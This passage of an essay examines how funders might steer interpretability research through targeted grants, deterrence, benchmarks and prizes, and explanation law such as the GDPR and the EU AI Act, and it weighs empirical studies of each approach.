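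ARPA-E's awards are also large, averaging about $2.5 million. It has given more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects, according to E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*. The average project receives about as much as the NIH sets aside for a whole call. The larger shift fits Myers's claim that changing direction is expensive, but it could equally come from ARPA-E's effort to recruit outsiders. Both may have helped, so an agency that copies only the recruitment, with grants a tenth of the size, may see a smaller shift.

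In Sweden, winning a targeted grant seems to have made no difference to the direction of scientists' research. Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, studied targeted calls by the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research. An earlier version of the study, *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (2023), counted 21 calls between 2011 and 2018. For each call, they compared the winners and the rejected applicants with similar scientists who had not applied. Applicants moved towards the topic more than non-applicants did, but winners moved no further than rejected applicants. Differences in how much winners and rejected applicants published afterwards did not explain the result.

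Mancuso and Broström had expected two effects. One is a funding effect, in which winners move because they have promised to do the work and have the money for it. The other is an application effect, in which anyone who writes a proposal may move, because they have read about the topic, formed ideas and met possible collaborators. A rejected applicant can then pursue the project with other money or do a smaller version without any. The Swedish results look like an application effect with no visible funding effect. But they would look much the same if applicants had already been planning to move, and the two economists say they have not definitively separated these explanations. If the application effect is real, funders get more for their money, because they also influence applicants they never pay.

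The results differ again when researchers compare recipients of two kinds of grant rather than winners and losers. In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen (2024) studied 10,475 British grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. They matched recipients of targeted grants, whose aims the funder had set, with people who had proposed their own aims, and used citation links between papers to track each person's mix of topics. Recipients of targeted grants changed their interests more. When the grants ended, both groups tended to return to their original interests, much as Myers's medical scientists did.

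The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) made a similar comparison in Norway and Switzerland. *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* reports that topics changed gradually and by similar amounts under both kinds of grant. An earlier outline of the same project, *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, describes more than 10,000 grants from 100 targeted programmes and over 80,000 from 70 others, although it also includes a Danish foundation.

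RoRI's team found a distinctive focus in papers that acknowledged a targeted grant, but much less change across everything the same researchers published. A laboratory head with a targeted grant might write three papers on the grant's topic and ten on the laboratory's usual ones. Someone who read only the grant's final report would conclude that the laboratory had changed direction. RoRI also warns that funders use the label "targeted" for programmes with very different aims, and that its analysis left out patents and contacts with the users of research.

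Some of these results conflict less than they seem to. In the American energy study, Popp and colleagues found that funded scientists moved further than their controls. If most of those controls had never applied for funding, the Swedish applicants would probably have shown the same difference, because they moved further than non-applicants whether or not they won grants. The American result therefore doesn't show that the money itself caused the movement, although the larger effect under ARPA-E makes it more likely that programme design matters.

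Myers and the Swedish study disagree more directly, because both compared grant winners with losers. Myers's method is stronger, but the countries may also differ. An American medical scientist who loses a grant may be unable to run the experiment, while a Swedish one may have a university budget to fall back on. This is a guess, but it would explain why money mattered in the United States but not in Sweden. It also matters for interpretability, because a rejected applicant with a university salary and access to a small open model can often start the project anyway.

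The British results are harder to reconcile with the Norwegian and Swiss ones, because both studies compared targeted with open grants and looked at researchers' wider publications. The programmes may have differed, as RoRI suggests, and a finding of "no clear evidence" does not rule out a small effect. An agency should expect a targeted call to attract researchers who already work near the topic and support their work on it for a few years, but should not count on them staying after that.

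### Steering by deterrence

Governments can also push researchers away from a topic, and this seems to take much less money. In February 2025, US federal agencies began enforcing lists of discouraged words, including "diversity", "transgender" and "climate change", in grant applications and other documents. Researchers who used them risked losing their funding. By January 2026, the NSF had cancelled or suspended 1,996 grants.

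In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) examined how economists reacted. Economists usually circulate working papers before peer review, so a change in their behaviour shows up quickly. The team collected 14,412 papers from 2020 to 2025 and searched them for the listed words. Since "equity" can mean shares in a company and "race" can mean a contest, the team used a language model to sort the words by context. It then compared economists at American universities that relied heavily on NSF money with those at universities that relied on it less, before and after the lists appeared.

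At the more dependent universities, the probability that a paper's abstract used a listed word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to the others. Comparisons with British universities also showed a drop. Papers that acknowledged NSF funding did not account for it, so economists seem to have been protecting their future prospects as well as their current grants, which Rohner and colleagues call self-censorship.

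It's less certain that the economists changed what they studied. Most papers that came out in 2025 must have begun earlier, so some authors may have changed their wording or emphasis, or held a paper back. The team found similar results in the full texts, so authors probably didn't just edit their abstracts, but searching either one would miss synonyms. The study also measures a difference between universities, so it doesn't show how much economists everywhere were avoiding these subjects.

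Even so, the contrast with Myers is striking. A scientist has to learn a new topic before working on it, but can often drop a topic and continue with the rest of an existing programme. A threat also affects scientists without a grant, because they may want one later. Polanyi was right at least that suppressing research is easier than shaping it. An agency that announces which interpretability methods it considers a waste of money may therefore discourage far more work than it would have funded.

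### A $20 million interpretability call

Suppose an agency has $20 million and wants established researchers from other fields to take up interpretability. Assume that each would have to change direction by 30% and that Myers's estimate for medical scientists applies to them. Each must then expect $4 million, and

$20 million ÷ $4 million = 5 researchers.

Dividing the money differently doesn't help. An applicant with a one-in-four chance of winning would need a $16 million prize to have expected winnings of $4 million, and the expected winnings of all applicants together can't exceed the budget. The agency could award forty grants of $500,000 and report forty interpretability projects, but most of the grants would probably go to people already close to the field.

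Five is probably too low for interpretability. Biomedical laboratories own equipment that often costs more than $100,000 an item, while an interpretability researcher mainly needs programming skill and access to models and computing. Many people are also curious about AI and would accept less money to study it. But interpretability has no settled body of knowledge for newcomers to learn, and a senior scientist might hesitate to give up a reputation for a field whose standards may change. Nobody has estimated the switching cost for interpretability, so the lower figures in the table are assumptions.

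Doctoral students have less to give up. If a student costs $100,000 a year for five years, including tuition, overheads and computing, the same $20 million would pay for 40 students. If half of them would have studied interpretability anyway, the programme would add 20 people to the field.

| Use of the $20 million | Assumed cost per person added | People added |
|---|---|---|
| Established researchers, at Myers's estimate | $4 million | 5 |
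| Established researchers, at half that cost | $2 million | 10 |
| Established researchers, at a quarter of that cost | $1 million | 20 |
| Doctoral students, none of whom would have come anyway | $500,000 | 40 |
| Doctoral students, half of whom would have come anyway | $1 million | 20 |

So students are the better choice if established researchers are anywhere near as expensive to move as Myers's scientists. The advantage disappears if moving an established researcher costs only $1 million and half of the students would have come anyway. Students also need several years before they can lead projects, which matters to anyone who expects very powerful AI soon. But they may stay longer, because they have no earlier specialty to return to. Some will join AI companies, where they may still work on interpretability, but the agency will have no say in what they study.

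Forty students also need supervisors. If each supervisor takes two, the programme needs twenty people who already know the field. An agency could combine the two approaches by paying a few established scientists to retrain and then giving them students, which would also bring in methods from other fields.

Economists have only begun to study whether governments can increase the supply of researchers in a field rather than move a fixed number around. *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists* (Dugoua, 2025) points out that economic models of energy policy often assume a fixed supply, so a subsidy for clean technology must take scientists away from something else. Dugoua's project tests this assumption using doctoral dissertations on energy technology from 1980 to 2020. The same slides cite earlier work in which new inventors responded less than those already in clean energy, so newcomers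 may not always be the easiest to attract. The Sloan Foundation, which paid for Popp's research, raised the related concern that established researchers who switch may speed up work in the new area but leave their old subjects behind. If a grant draws five good neuroscientists into interpretability, neuroscience loses their work, and the agency's accounts don't record that loss.

### Evaluating a call

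An agency that wants to know whether its call worked has to prepare before it announces the winners. The most useful step is to choose by lottery among proposals that reviewers rate equally. If 30 proposals tie for the last 15 grants, a lottery creates two groups that differ only by chance, and the agency can follow both. This allows a comparison like Myers's without waiting for an accident of budgeting. An estimate from only 30 people will be rough, so agencies with similar calls would benefit from pooling their results.

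A lottery can't detect an application effect, because everyone in it has applied. The agency could test for one by inviting a random half of the eligible departments to apply in the first round and the rest a year later. If researchers in the departments invited first move towards the topic sooner, including those who applied and lost, the call itself is influencing people. If winners move no further than losers, as in Sweden, the agency might do better to fund more workshops and small planning grants, and fewer large awards.

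The evaluator should collect everything the researchers publish, because papers that acknowledge the grant will nearly always match its topic. The measurements should also continue for several years after the money ends, since both Myers and the British study found that researchers tended to go back. Some movement is normal in any case. RoRI's Josie Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical researchers for *Why researchers change direction*, which reports that changes between the grant and the resulting publication are common. The researchers put these changes down to luck, failure, collaborators and sudden demands from their institutions, such as moving malaria researchers to COVID. One interviewee compared some funders to trains, which can only reach a fixed destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore. An evaluator who counts every departure from the original proposal as a failure will penalise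 funders that let researchers explore.

Topic scores have a more serious weakness in an unsettled field, because they work best where researchers use words in the same way. Even in medicine, the automatic indexer that Myers used wrongly classified the "elasticity" in his title as the mechanical property of materials. In interpretability, a "feature" can be an entry on a loan application or a direction in a model's activations, depending on who is writing. Applicants can also raise their scores by copying terms from the grant call.

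The similarity scores also don't show which explanation a paper supports. The DeepMind team's negative results on sparse autoencoders would score very close to a call for work on sparse autoencoders, and so would a paper defending the method. If a call moved a hundred researchers to the topic, the scores would show the same success whether the researchers confirmed the theory behind it, refuted it or never tested it.

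This is why the studies in this section, which mostly cover established fields, provide so little evidence about steering theory. The sociologists Gläser and Laudel found a convincing theoretical argument that research councils can influence the development of ideas, but nobody had explored in depth how this happens. Most studies examined how panels choose proposals and, if they considered the effect on research content at all, assumed it followed from that choice. Gläser and Laudel also objected to judging funding by a single grant, since most researchers combine money from several sources.

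They recommend combining publication data with close study of how researchers work. For an interpretability call, that could mean interviewing successful and unsuccessful applicants at the start and again after the grants end, asking what they think a model's features are and what evidence would change their minds. Researchers from rival schools of thought could then read a sample of the applicants' papers without knowing who had received money, and judge whether the explanations had changed along with the topics.

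## Steering through benchmarks, shared tasks and prizes

A funder can also change what researchers do by announcing how it will score their work. In a shared task, competing groups work with the same data, and one rule ranks their results. AI researchers usually call the data and the rule together a benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) breaks a benchmark into four parts: something to predict, a dataset divided between training and evaluation, a measure of success and a public leaderboard. None of these parts specifies a method, but every method suits some data and measures better than others. Once grants or publications depend on the score, researchers have a reason to adopt whichever method is winning.

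### Speech recognition after the ALPAC report

In 1966 the ALPAC committee, led by John Pierce of Bell Labs, gave the US government a pessimistic report on machine translation. Funding agencies lost interest in the subject, according to *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021). Three years later Pierce published a harsher letter about speech recognition, comparing its appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. According to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), his criticism largely ended American funding for computational linguistics until 1986, except for one more attempt at speech recognition in the early 1970s.

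The rest of AI had the opposite experience. From the early 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, gave a few leading groups millions of dollars a year with few conditions. The groups' leaders disagreed about what intelligence was. John McCarthy thought it was logical reasoning, while Marvin Minsky thought it emerged from many simple parts interacting. They had no test that both would accept. DARPA's managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, so they watched the speakers at meetings for "body language, perspiration, and nervousness". Koch and Peterson describe early AI as a protoscience, which is close to what Kuhn meant by a field without a paradigm. By the mid-1980s many of the field's promises had failed, and much of its funding was disappearing.

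In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, proposed a contest in which each team would write a program to transcribe recordings the team had not heard. The team whose program got the most words right would win the grant, but every team would have to share its methods. Sears's colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987. In *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, Church (2017) argues that nobody in America could have got funding for any other kind of speech and language programme at the time.

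Speech researchers usually report such results as a word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S counts wrong words, D missed words, I added words and N the words actually spoken. A program that gets 12 words wrong, misses 5 and adds 3 in a 200-word recording has an error rate of 20/200, or 10%. Researchers with quite different theories of language could accept this measure, because they agreed about what the speaker had said.

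Two programs competed in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University entered a rule-based system, in which experts write down how to recognise sounds and words. The company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as the output of a chain of unobserved states, each of which tends to produce certain sounds. Given a recording A, such a system looks for the words W that maximise

P(A | W) × P(W).

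The first factor is the probability that those words would sound like the recording, and the second is the probability that anyone would say them. Engineers estimate both from examples. A BBN scientist told Koch and Peterson that linguists used to deride this as "dumb engineering". The approach won narrowly in 1987 and decisively the next year, when five more teams took part.

DARPA had not asked for statistical methods, but the shared recordings were especially useful to BBN's engineers, who could improve their estimates by adding examples, while engineers with rule-based systems had to work out why the system had made each mistake. A discovery about language, such as why two vowels sound alike in one accent, also improved a program's score only if it helped the program transcribe more words correctly.

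Machine translation later moved in the same direction. DARPA paid for large collections of text and for statistical systems. From 2002, many researchers scored translations with BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that a system's output shares with a human translation. A rule-based system that wrote "the physician departed" would lose points if the human translator had written "the doctor left". A statistical system trained on similar texts was more likely to produce the usual wording, whether or not it captured the sentence's meaning better.

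The shift to statistical methods went well beyond the contests. Church and Liberman recall that very few papers at the main computational linguistics conferences were statistical in 1990, and that nearly all were a decade later.

### Whether benchmarks gave AI one dominant approach

Koch and Peterson extend this history to the whole of AI. They interviewed 45 people and analysed 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018, and argue that benchmarking helped turn the field into a "monoculture" devoted to ever-larger neural networks. If a researcher has to beat the best existing score to publish in a prestigious venue, the safest project is a small improvement on the current winner. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by more than ten percentage points. Papers on neural networks multiplied from 2013, while output on other approaches stagnated.

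The timing fits poorly with a simple version of this claim. Benchmarks spread from the late 1980s, but for about 25 years several approaches flourished under them, including decision trees, Bayesian networks and support vector machines. Koch and Peterson attribute this to reviewers who still cared about things besides accuracy, and to limited data and computing, which kept the approaches competitive with one another. If so, scoring alone did not produce the monoculture. Graphics processors had also made large networks much faster to train, and ImageNet supplied 1.3 million labelled images. Companies then took over much of the spending. By 2022, Google, Microsoft and Meta were putting at least $20 billion a year into AI research, compared with just over $6 billion from the US government. Those changes might have concentrated the field even without leaderboards.

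The publication data can't separate these causes. Koch and Peterson counted papers that mentioned each approach, and they acknowledge that the losing approaches mostly held steady while the field grew. Newcomers would have produced the same pattern by choosing the most promising method. There is also no comparison field with the same chips and data but no benchmarks. Neural networks may also have been better at what most people wanted from AI, in which case much of the concentration was a sensible response to evidence.

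DARPA's role may also have been smaller. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* traces benchmarks back to the late 1950s, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) credits much of their later popularity in machine learning to David Aha, a graduate student who put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* describes the contests as taking place amid long funding shortages. Researchers short of money would probably have been open to new methods anyway.

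There is better support for the idea that benchmarks let unfashionable methods win. Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of the researchers interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), thinks that without ImageNet the field might have taken many more years to accept neural networks, because they were so stigmatized. A panel of eminent scientists choosing Polanyi's "growing points" in 2005 would probably have passed them over. So a leaderboard can correct experts' prejudices, but only in favour of a method that already scores well. Neural networks had scored unimpressively for years, and they survived because a few researchers, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, kept working on them.

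In the abstract of a later version, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, Koch and Peterson make a more careful claim. They describe a "symbiosis" in which benchmarks rewarded accuracy, where large networks excelled, while the networks' opacity made it harder to judge research in other ways. That seems about right. Benchmarks probably sped up and increased a concentration on large networks that cheap computing and company money would have caused to some extent anyway.

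Benchmarks also let AI researchers count correct answers instead of arguing about what intelligence is. This did little harm to people who only wanted accurate transcripts, but it would do much more harm in interpretability. People fund that field to get explanations, and a score designed without settling what an explanation is might reward tools that don't provide any.

### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

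DARPA tried to direct research on explanation through its Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. The goal, quoted in Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, was to help users "understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The programme's manager, David Gunning, began from questions a user might ask. His November 2017 briefing, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, lists several, including why the system did something, when it fails and how to correct an error.

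In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha divide the work into three problems: building models that are easier to explain, designing ways to present the explanations, and understanding the psychology of what makes an explanation effective. Eleven teams worked on the first two problems, with considerable freedom to choose their methods. DARPA steered them mainly by defining success in terms of an explanation's effect on the person who received it.

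The teams tested this with volunteers, measuring whether users were satisfied with the explanations, could predict what the system would do, did their own task better and trusted the system to the right degree. An explanation can improve results on some of these measures and worsen them on others. Suppose a system is wrong about 20 of 100 images, and analysts normally accept 16 of those mistakes. If persuasive explanations lead them to accept 19, they may report more satisfaction and more trust while doing their job worse.

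*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, the programme's own retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved users' performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of reading an explanation could make performance worse. It found no universal solution to explainable AI. These findings about users are useful to designers of medical software, for example, but they did little to decide between theories of what an explanation is. The teams also worked on different systems and tasks, so DARPA could not rank them as it had ranked speech recognisers.

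### Explanations that do not depend on the model

Work outside the programme soon showed why user satisfaction is weak evidence. Researchers had often judged saliency maps, the image highlights that Hendrycks and Hiscott later criticised, by whether they looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that did not depend on anyone's opinion of what a good map looks like.

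In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers and made the maps again. This erased everything the model had learned, so a map that explains what the model learned should change a great deal. In the second, they trained a model on images with shuffled labels, so that it had no real relationship between images and labels to learn. Some methods produced much the same maps as before. Adebayo and colleagues compared these methods to edge detectors, which trace the outlines in a picture without using any model. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird may think the model has recognised the bird, when the method has only copied the outline from the photograph. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed.

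The tests also had weaknesses. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a reply arguing that the result depends on the images. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, there is little else to highlight, so maps from trained and random models may look alike even if the method is not at fault. The critics combined several objects in one picture, so that a method had to pick out the relevant one. Guided backpropagation passed this version after failing the original tests. Comparing maps is also less objective than it sounds, since some numerical measures registered a clear difference between maps that looked nearly the same.

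Other researchers quickly began designing methods to pass the sanity checks for saliency maps. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* appeared in May 2019. Passing is a reasonable goal, but it shows only that a map depends on the model, which is much weaker than showing that the map explains the model.

Checks that an explanation of a model depends on the model suit an unsettled field better than rankings do. Researchers who disagree about what counts as an explanation can still agree on this requirement. A funder can therefore require the check without taking a side, and spend less on methods that fail it.

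### What a score for interpretability could measure

A funder who wants to rank methods has to decide what the ranking is for. One option is to test how well each method recovers a known mechanism planted in a model. Suppose researchers build a network in which ten components do a task, and a tool identifies twelve, eight of them correctly. The tool has found 80% of the mechanism, and 67% of the components it identified are right. A planted mechanism is the closest equivalent to a transcript with a known answer. Some researchers use a looser version, training a secret into a model and asking others to extract it.

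Benchmarks that plant a known mechanism in a model favour mechanistic interpretability, especially methods that look for the kind of component the organisers planted. A linear probe that reliably predicts the resulting behaviour would score zero, because it doesn't identify any components. Organisers also plant mechanisms they know how to build, which are probably tidier than the ones that training produces. The low scores of sparse autoencoders on artificial data are a good reason for caution about them, but high scores would not have shown that they work as well on ordinary trained models.

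A second option is to ask whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do, and to score

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

If people predict a loan model's decisions correctly 70% of the time unaided and 82% of the time with an explanation, the explanation scores 12 points. This method is fairer to competing schools of research because any of them can submit an explanation. On ordinary cases, though, it favours short summaries of behaviour, such as a list of the form entries that usually matter. A statistical model fitted to past decisions might score even higher without anyone looking inside the original model. The method also gives almost no weight to rare failures. If a hidden trigger changes one decision in a thousand, an explanation that omits the trigger can still be 99.9% accurate.

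The choice of test cases therefore matters as much as the formula. Mechanistic explanations are most likely to do well on unfamiliar inputs, where past behaviour is a poor guide. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026) cites recent studies in which researchers used a model's internal mechanisms to predict its errors on data unlike its training data. An organiser who draws test cases from everyday use will get a different winner from one who seeks out unusual cases.

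The third option is to measure usefulness in an audit. Organisers could give equally skilled teams the same flawed models and the same number of hours, but let only some of them use the tool being tested. If the teams with the tool find 11 of 20 flaws and the others find 8, the tool looks helpful, but the difference could easily be luck. This score favours the pragmatic programme because any method that finds flaws counts, including clever questioning of the model. A research programme that might give a full explanation in ten years would get no credit for that potential.

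Existing benchmarks already reflect such choices. MIB tests how well methods find circuits and how well they locate where a network stores an intermediate result, such as the digit carried in a sum. AxBench compares ways of steering a language model, and prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods on it. A reader could get the impression from MIB alone that rival mechanistic methods are making progress, and from AxBench alone that there is little reason to use them, and both impressions could be accurate.

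### Martian's prize and the actionability criterion

Martian, a company that works on interpretability, has offered $1 million for progress on four problems: findings that don't generalise, tools nobody uses, incomplete explanations and methods that don't scale to the largest models. It thinks scientific fields mature when they converge on good benchmarks, and it wants entrants to build some. It warns against comparing interpretability methods only with each other, which it calls "grading on a curve". The best of three weak methods can look like progress even when an ordinary linear probe beats them all.

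The prize leaves methods open, and Martian calls its list of approaches "merely suggestions". The prize has more influence through its choice of subject, which is models that write computer code. Martian chose code because researchers can run a program, inspect each step and often say exactly whether the result is correct, which makes claims easier to test. The focus on code also favours explanations that resemble algorithms, and a method that works well on code may not help with a model that flatters its users, where there is no program to run and no exact standard of correctness.

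Martian also asks for a formal account of what makes an explanation correct, which a prize committee would ideally have before judging entries. The company acknowledges that current evaluation standards lack a shared theory, so its judges will have to use their discretion. Reviewers of the announcement included Neel Nanda, whose team proposed the pragmatic programme, and Hadas Orgad and Mor Geva, who argue for their own practical standard.

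In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose actionability as the standard, judging interpretability by the decisions it makes possible outside the field. Work counts as actionable if it leads people to do something they would not otherwise have done, such as removing harmful training data or overriding a diagnosis. The paper grades actionability on two scales, for how precisely the work specifies the action and how well anyone has tested that the action helps. A sentence saying a finding "could inform safety research" scores low on both, while a method for correcting a model's factual error, published with code and compared with retraining, would score high.

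Orgad and colleagues blame the field's incentives for much of the problem. Reviewers accept papers for new methods without requiring an application, and they may dismiss an application as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who marked them as not actionable enough. The criterion would also address Martian's worry about weak competitors, because it requires comparison with simple alternatives.

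It is hard to know when to apply this criterion. One of the paper's examples is a 2021 finding by Geva and others that certain layers of a language model behave like a memory, matching patterns and returning associated information. The finding led to no particular recommendation at the time, so it belongs at the low end of both scales. Other researchers later built on it to edit facts stored in models, and their work belongs at the high end. A funder who had ranked proposals by actionability in 2021 might have rejected the original research and so delayed the work on editing. Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory research is vital and don't want every paper to lead to immediate action. But a criterion tends to lose such qualifications once a programme officer turns it into a question on an application form.

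The criterion also favors the pragmatic side of the field's main dispute. Someone who wants to understand networks fully can agree that understanding should eventually be useful and still object to scoring each step by its usefulness. This bias may be acceptable to an agency that wants safer medical or financial systems, since it has specific decisions in mind. An agency that wants to know whether large networks have any explanations people can follow should use a different criterion.

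### When to adopt a score

The usual objection to scoring a young field is that the score fixes a definition researchers still dispute. If grants depended on recovering planted features, students would learn methods for recovering features, and within a few years few people might be qualified to argue that features were the wrong thing to look for. DARPA's language evaluations had this problem to some extent. Sparck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, notes the claim that they raised performance, but also notes that they relied on very strong assumptions. Rankings can also be unreliable. *Position* (2026), an essay on research culture in machine learning, cites evidence that a method's rank often depends more on the test set than on the method.

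Defenders of scoring reply that rival approaches can't be compared without a shared test. They cite McCarthy and Minsky, who never settled their disagreement despite three decades of generous funding. DeepMind's team, by contrast, made sparse autoencoders a lower priority partly because of results on a test with an agreed score.

The reply is stronger when rival schools accept the outcome that the score measures. They did in speech recognition, and they do for some parts of interpretability, such as whether a prompt was harmful or whether an auditor found a planted flaw. The objection is stronger when scoring requires a decision about what a feature, a mechanism or an explanation is, because the test then in effect favours the school whose definition it uses. It is stronger still when a lot of money or most publications depend on a single score. A badly designed test does little damage if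 researchers run it once and argue about the result.

An agency can use this difference within one programme. It could fund a leaderboard for detecting harmful requests now, require every method that claims to explain a model to pass a randomisation check, and leave the deeper disputes unranked. If it starts a leaderboard, it should announce when it will end, since companies and laboratories that do well will want to keep it. It also needs benchmarks that differ from one another, because ten that always produce the same ranking steer a field about as narrowly as one. For AI systems that do research, *How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2026) suggests testing for this by checking that scores on a benchmark are hard to predict from existing evaluations.

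For the disputed questions, the agency could pay each school to write a benchmark and then run every school's method on all of them. With three schools, that gives nine results. Each method will probably do well on its own school's test, so the agency can ignore those three results. The other six are more informative, particularly if a method wins on a test that its critics designed.

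## Steering through law and access to models

Grants and leaderboards influence researchers who want the money or the recognition. A law can influence other researchers through the companies that might use their work. If a government requires banks to explain their lending decisions, banks will pay for ways to do it, and some researchers will try to supply them. Law also affects whether researchers can examine the models they want to explain. A government could create strong demand for explanations even if nobody outside the companies can study the models.

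### The dispute over a right to explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the best-known source of such a demand. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly agreed, but the organisation must then still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result.

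Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't mention explanations. Recital 71, in the preamble, lists "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards, but recitals only guide how the articles are interpreted and create no duties of their own. Other articles require organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved". That could mean a sentence about the purpose of a credit score, or an account of how a model weighed one applicant's income.

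Lawyers and computer scientists disagreed about whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation created a right to explanation. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that it would, and Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles later argued that the clause about meaningful information contained such a right. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) denied that a legally binding right existed. They added that even a binding right would cover only decisions that had serious effects and were made without human involvement.

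The EU's Court of Justice settled part of the dispute in February 2025. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. By then the GDPR had applied for almost seven years, and anyone building a compliance tool had been guessing what it required. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) was still consulting experts about what the regulation requires of an explanation.

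### Explaining a decision from outside the model

Wachter and colleagues thought the dispute had overlooked an easier way to help people. Someone refused a loan may want to understand the decision, challenge it, or find out how to get a different answer next time, and none of these requires knowing the model's internal logic. They proposed counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the facts that would have changed the result. For example, a bank could tell an applicant that it refused the loan because she earns £30,000 and would have offered one if she earned £45,000.

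To find a counterfactual, a researcher leaves the trained model f alone and searches for an altered application x′ that stays close to the real one, x, but produces the desired output y′. The search minimises

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises applications that don't get the desired result, the second penalises distance from the real application, and the researcher raises λ until the result is close enough. The distance that Wachter and colleagues suggested is

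d(x, x′) = sum over entries k of |x(k) − x′(k)| / MAD(k),

where MAD(k), the median absolute deviation, measures how much entry k usually varies between applicants. Suppose it is £10,000 for income and four years for time at the current address. If either an extra £15,000 or an extra eight years would have secured the loan, the distances are 1.5 and 2, so the search returns the income. This distance also tends to leave most entries unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

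Researchers who study adversarial perturbations were already using this kind of optimisation to find the smallest change to a picture that makes a model mislabel it. Wachter and colleagues pointed out that such a change is a counterfactual. They changed the measure of distance and the purpose of the search.

Their test on law students shows how much a counterfactual depends on the distance measure. A small neural network predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. Even this network had 941 weights, too many to describe to a student. The researchers asked what would have to be different for each student to get an average prediction. One black student had a grade-point average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. With an ordinary squared distance, the counterfactual was a white student with almost the same exam score and a grade-point average of 5.3, although American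 averages normally stop at 4. When the researchers adjusted the distance for how much each variable usually varies, the counterfactual for the same student and model was a white student with an average of 3.4 and an exam score of 33.4.

In both versions the student's race changed, which is evidence that the model treated black students worse. But a counterfactual in which race stays the same doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it reveals only some of the facts a decision depends on. Wachter and colleagues thought large statistical studies were a better way to find systematic bias.

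Counterfactual explanations are more useful to loan applicants than to researchers who want to know how the model works. The Court of Justice came close to endorsing them in 2025, when it suggested that it might be enough to tell applicants how far different data would have changed the result. Lenders may welcome that, but as a result this part of European law gives them little reason to pay for research into a model's internal computations.

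### Whether the law changed what researchers published

*Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) searched a large database of publications and found a rise in papers on explainable AI around 2018, which it notes "coincides" with the GDPR taking effect. Most papers on counterfactuals in explainable AI dated from 2019 or later.

This is weak evidence that the law caused the growth. Neural networks had been spreading since 2013, so more people had models they couldn't explain, and DARPA had launched its Explainable AI programme before the regulation took effect. The EU also adopted the regulation in 2016, two years before it took effect, so a rise in any year from 2016 on could have been attributed to it. A more convincing study would compare methods for decisions about people, which the regulation covers, with methods for explaining models that classify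 galaxies or play chess. If both grew at the same rate, the law probably added little.

The evidence for an effect is better for one method, counterfactual explanations. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues named the GDPR in their paper's title and assessed counterfactuals against the regulation's provisions. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review of the work that followed, treats the GDPR as part of the background to the field and cites official guidance that it requires explanations of specific decisions. The review considers counterfactuals well suited to this purpose but finds it unclear whether any of the techniques meet the letter of the law. Researchers have a reason to mention a law even if it didn't influence them, since it makes their work look useful. But Wachter and colleagues seem unlikely to have framed the method this way without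 the GDPR.

Later work has moved on to questions that no regulator posed. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) studies how difficult such explanations are to compute. A semifactual describes a change that would not have helped an applicant, for instance that the bank would have refused her even if she earned £5,000 more. Fermentation research developed in a similar way, starting with a distiller's problem and becoming a science whose researchers chose their own questions.

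### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act contains more explicit duties. Article 13 requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret their output and use it appropriately. Suppliers must also provide instructions that cover, among other things, the system's accuracy and known risks. Under Article 86, people who believe a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including credit scoring and hiring. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it can apply when a person made the final decision with the system's help.

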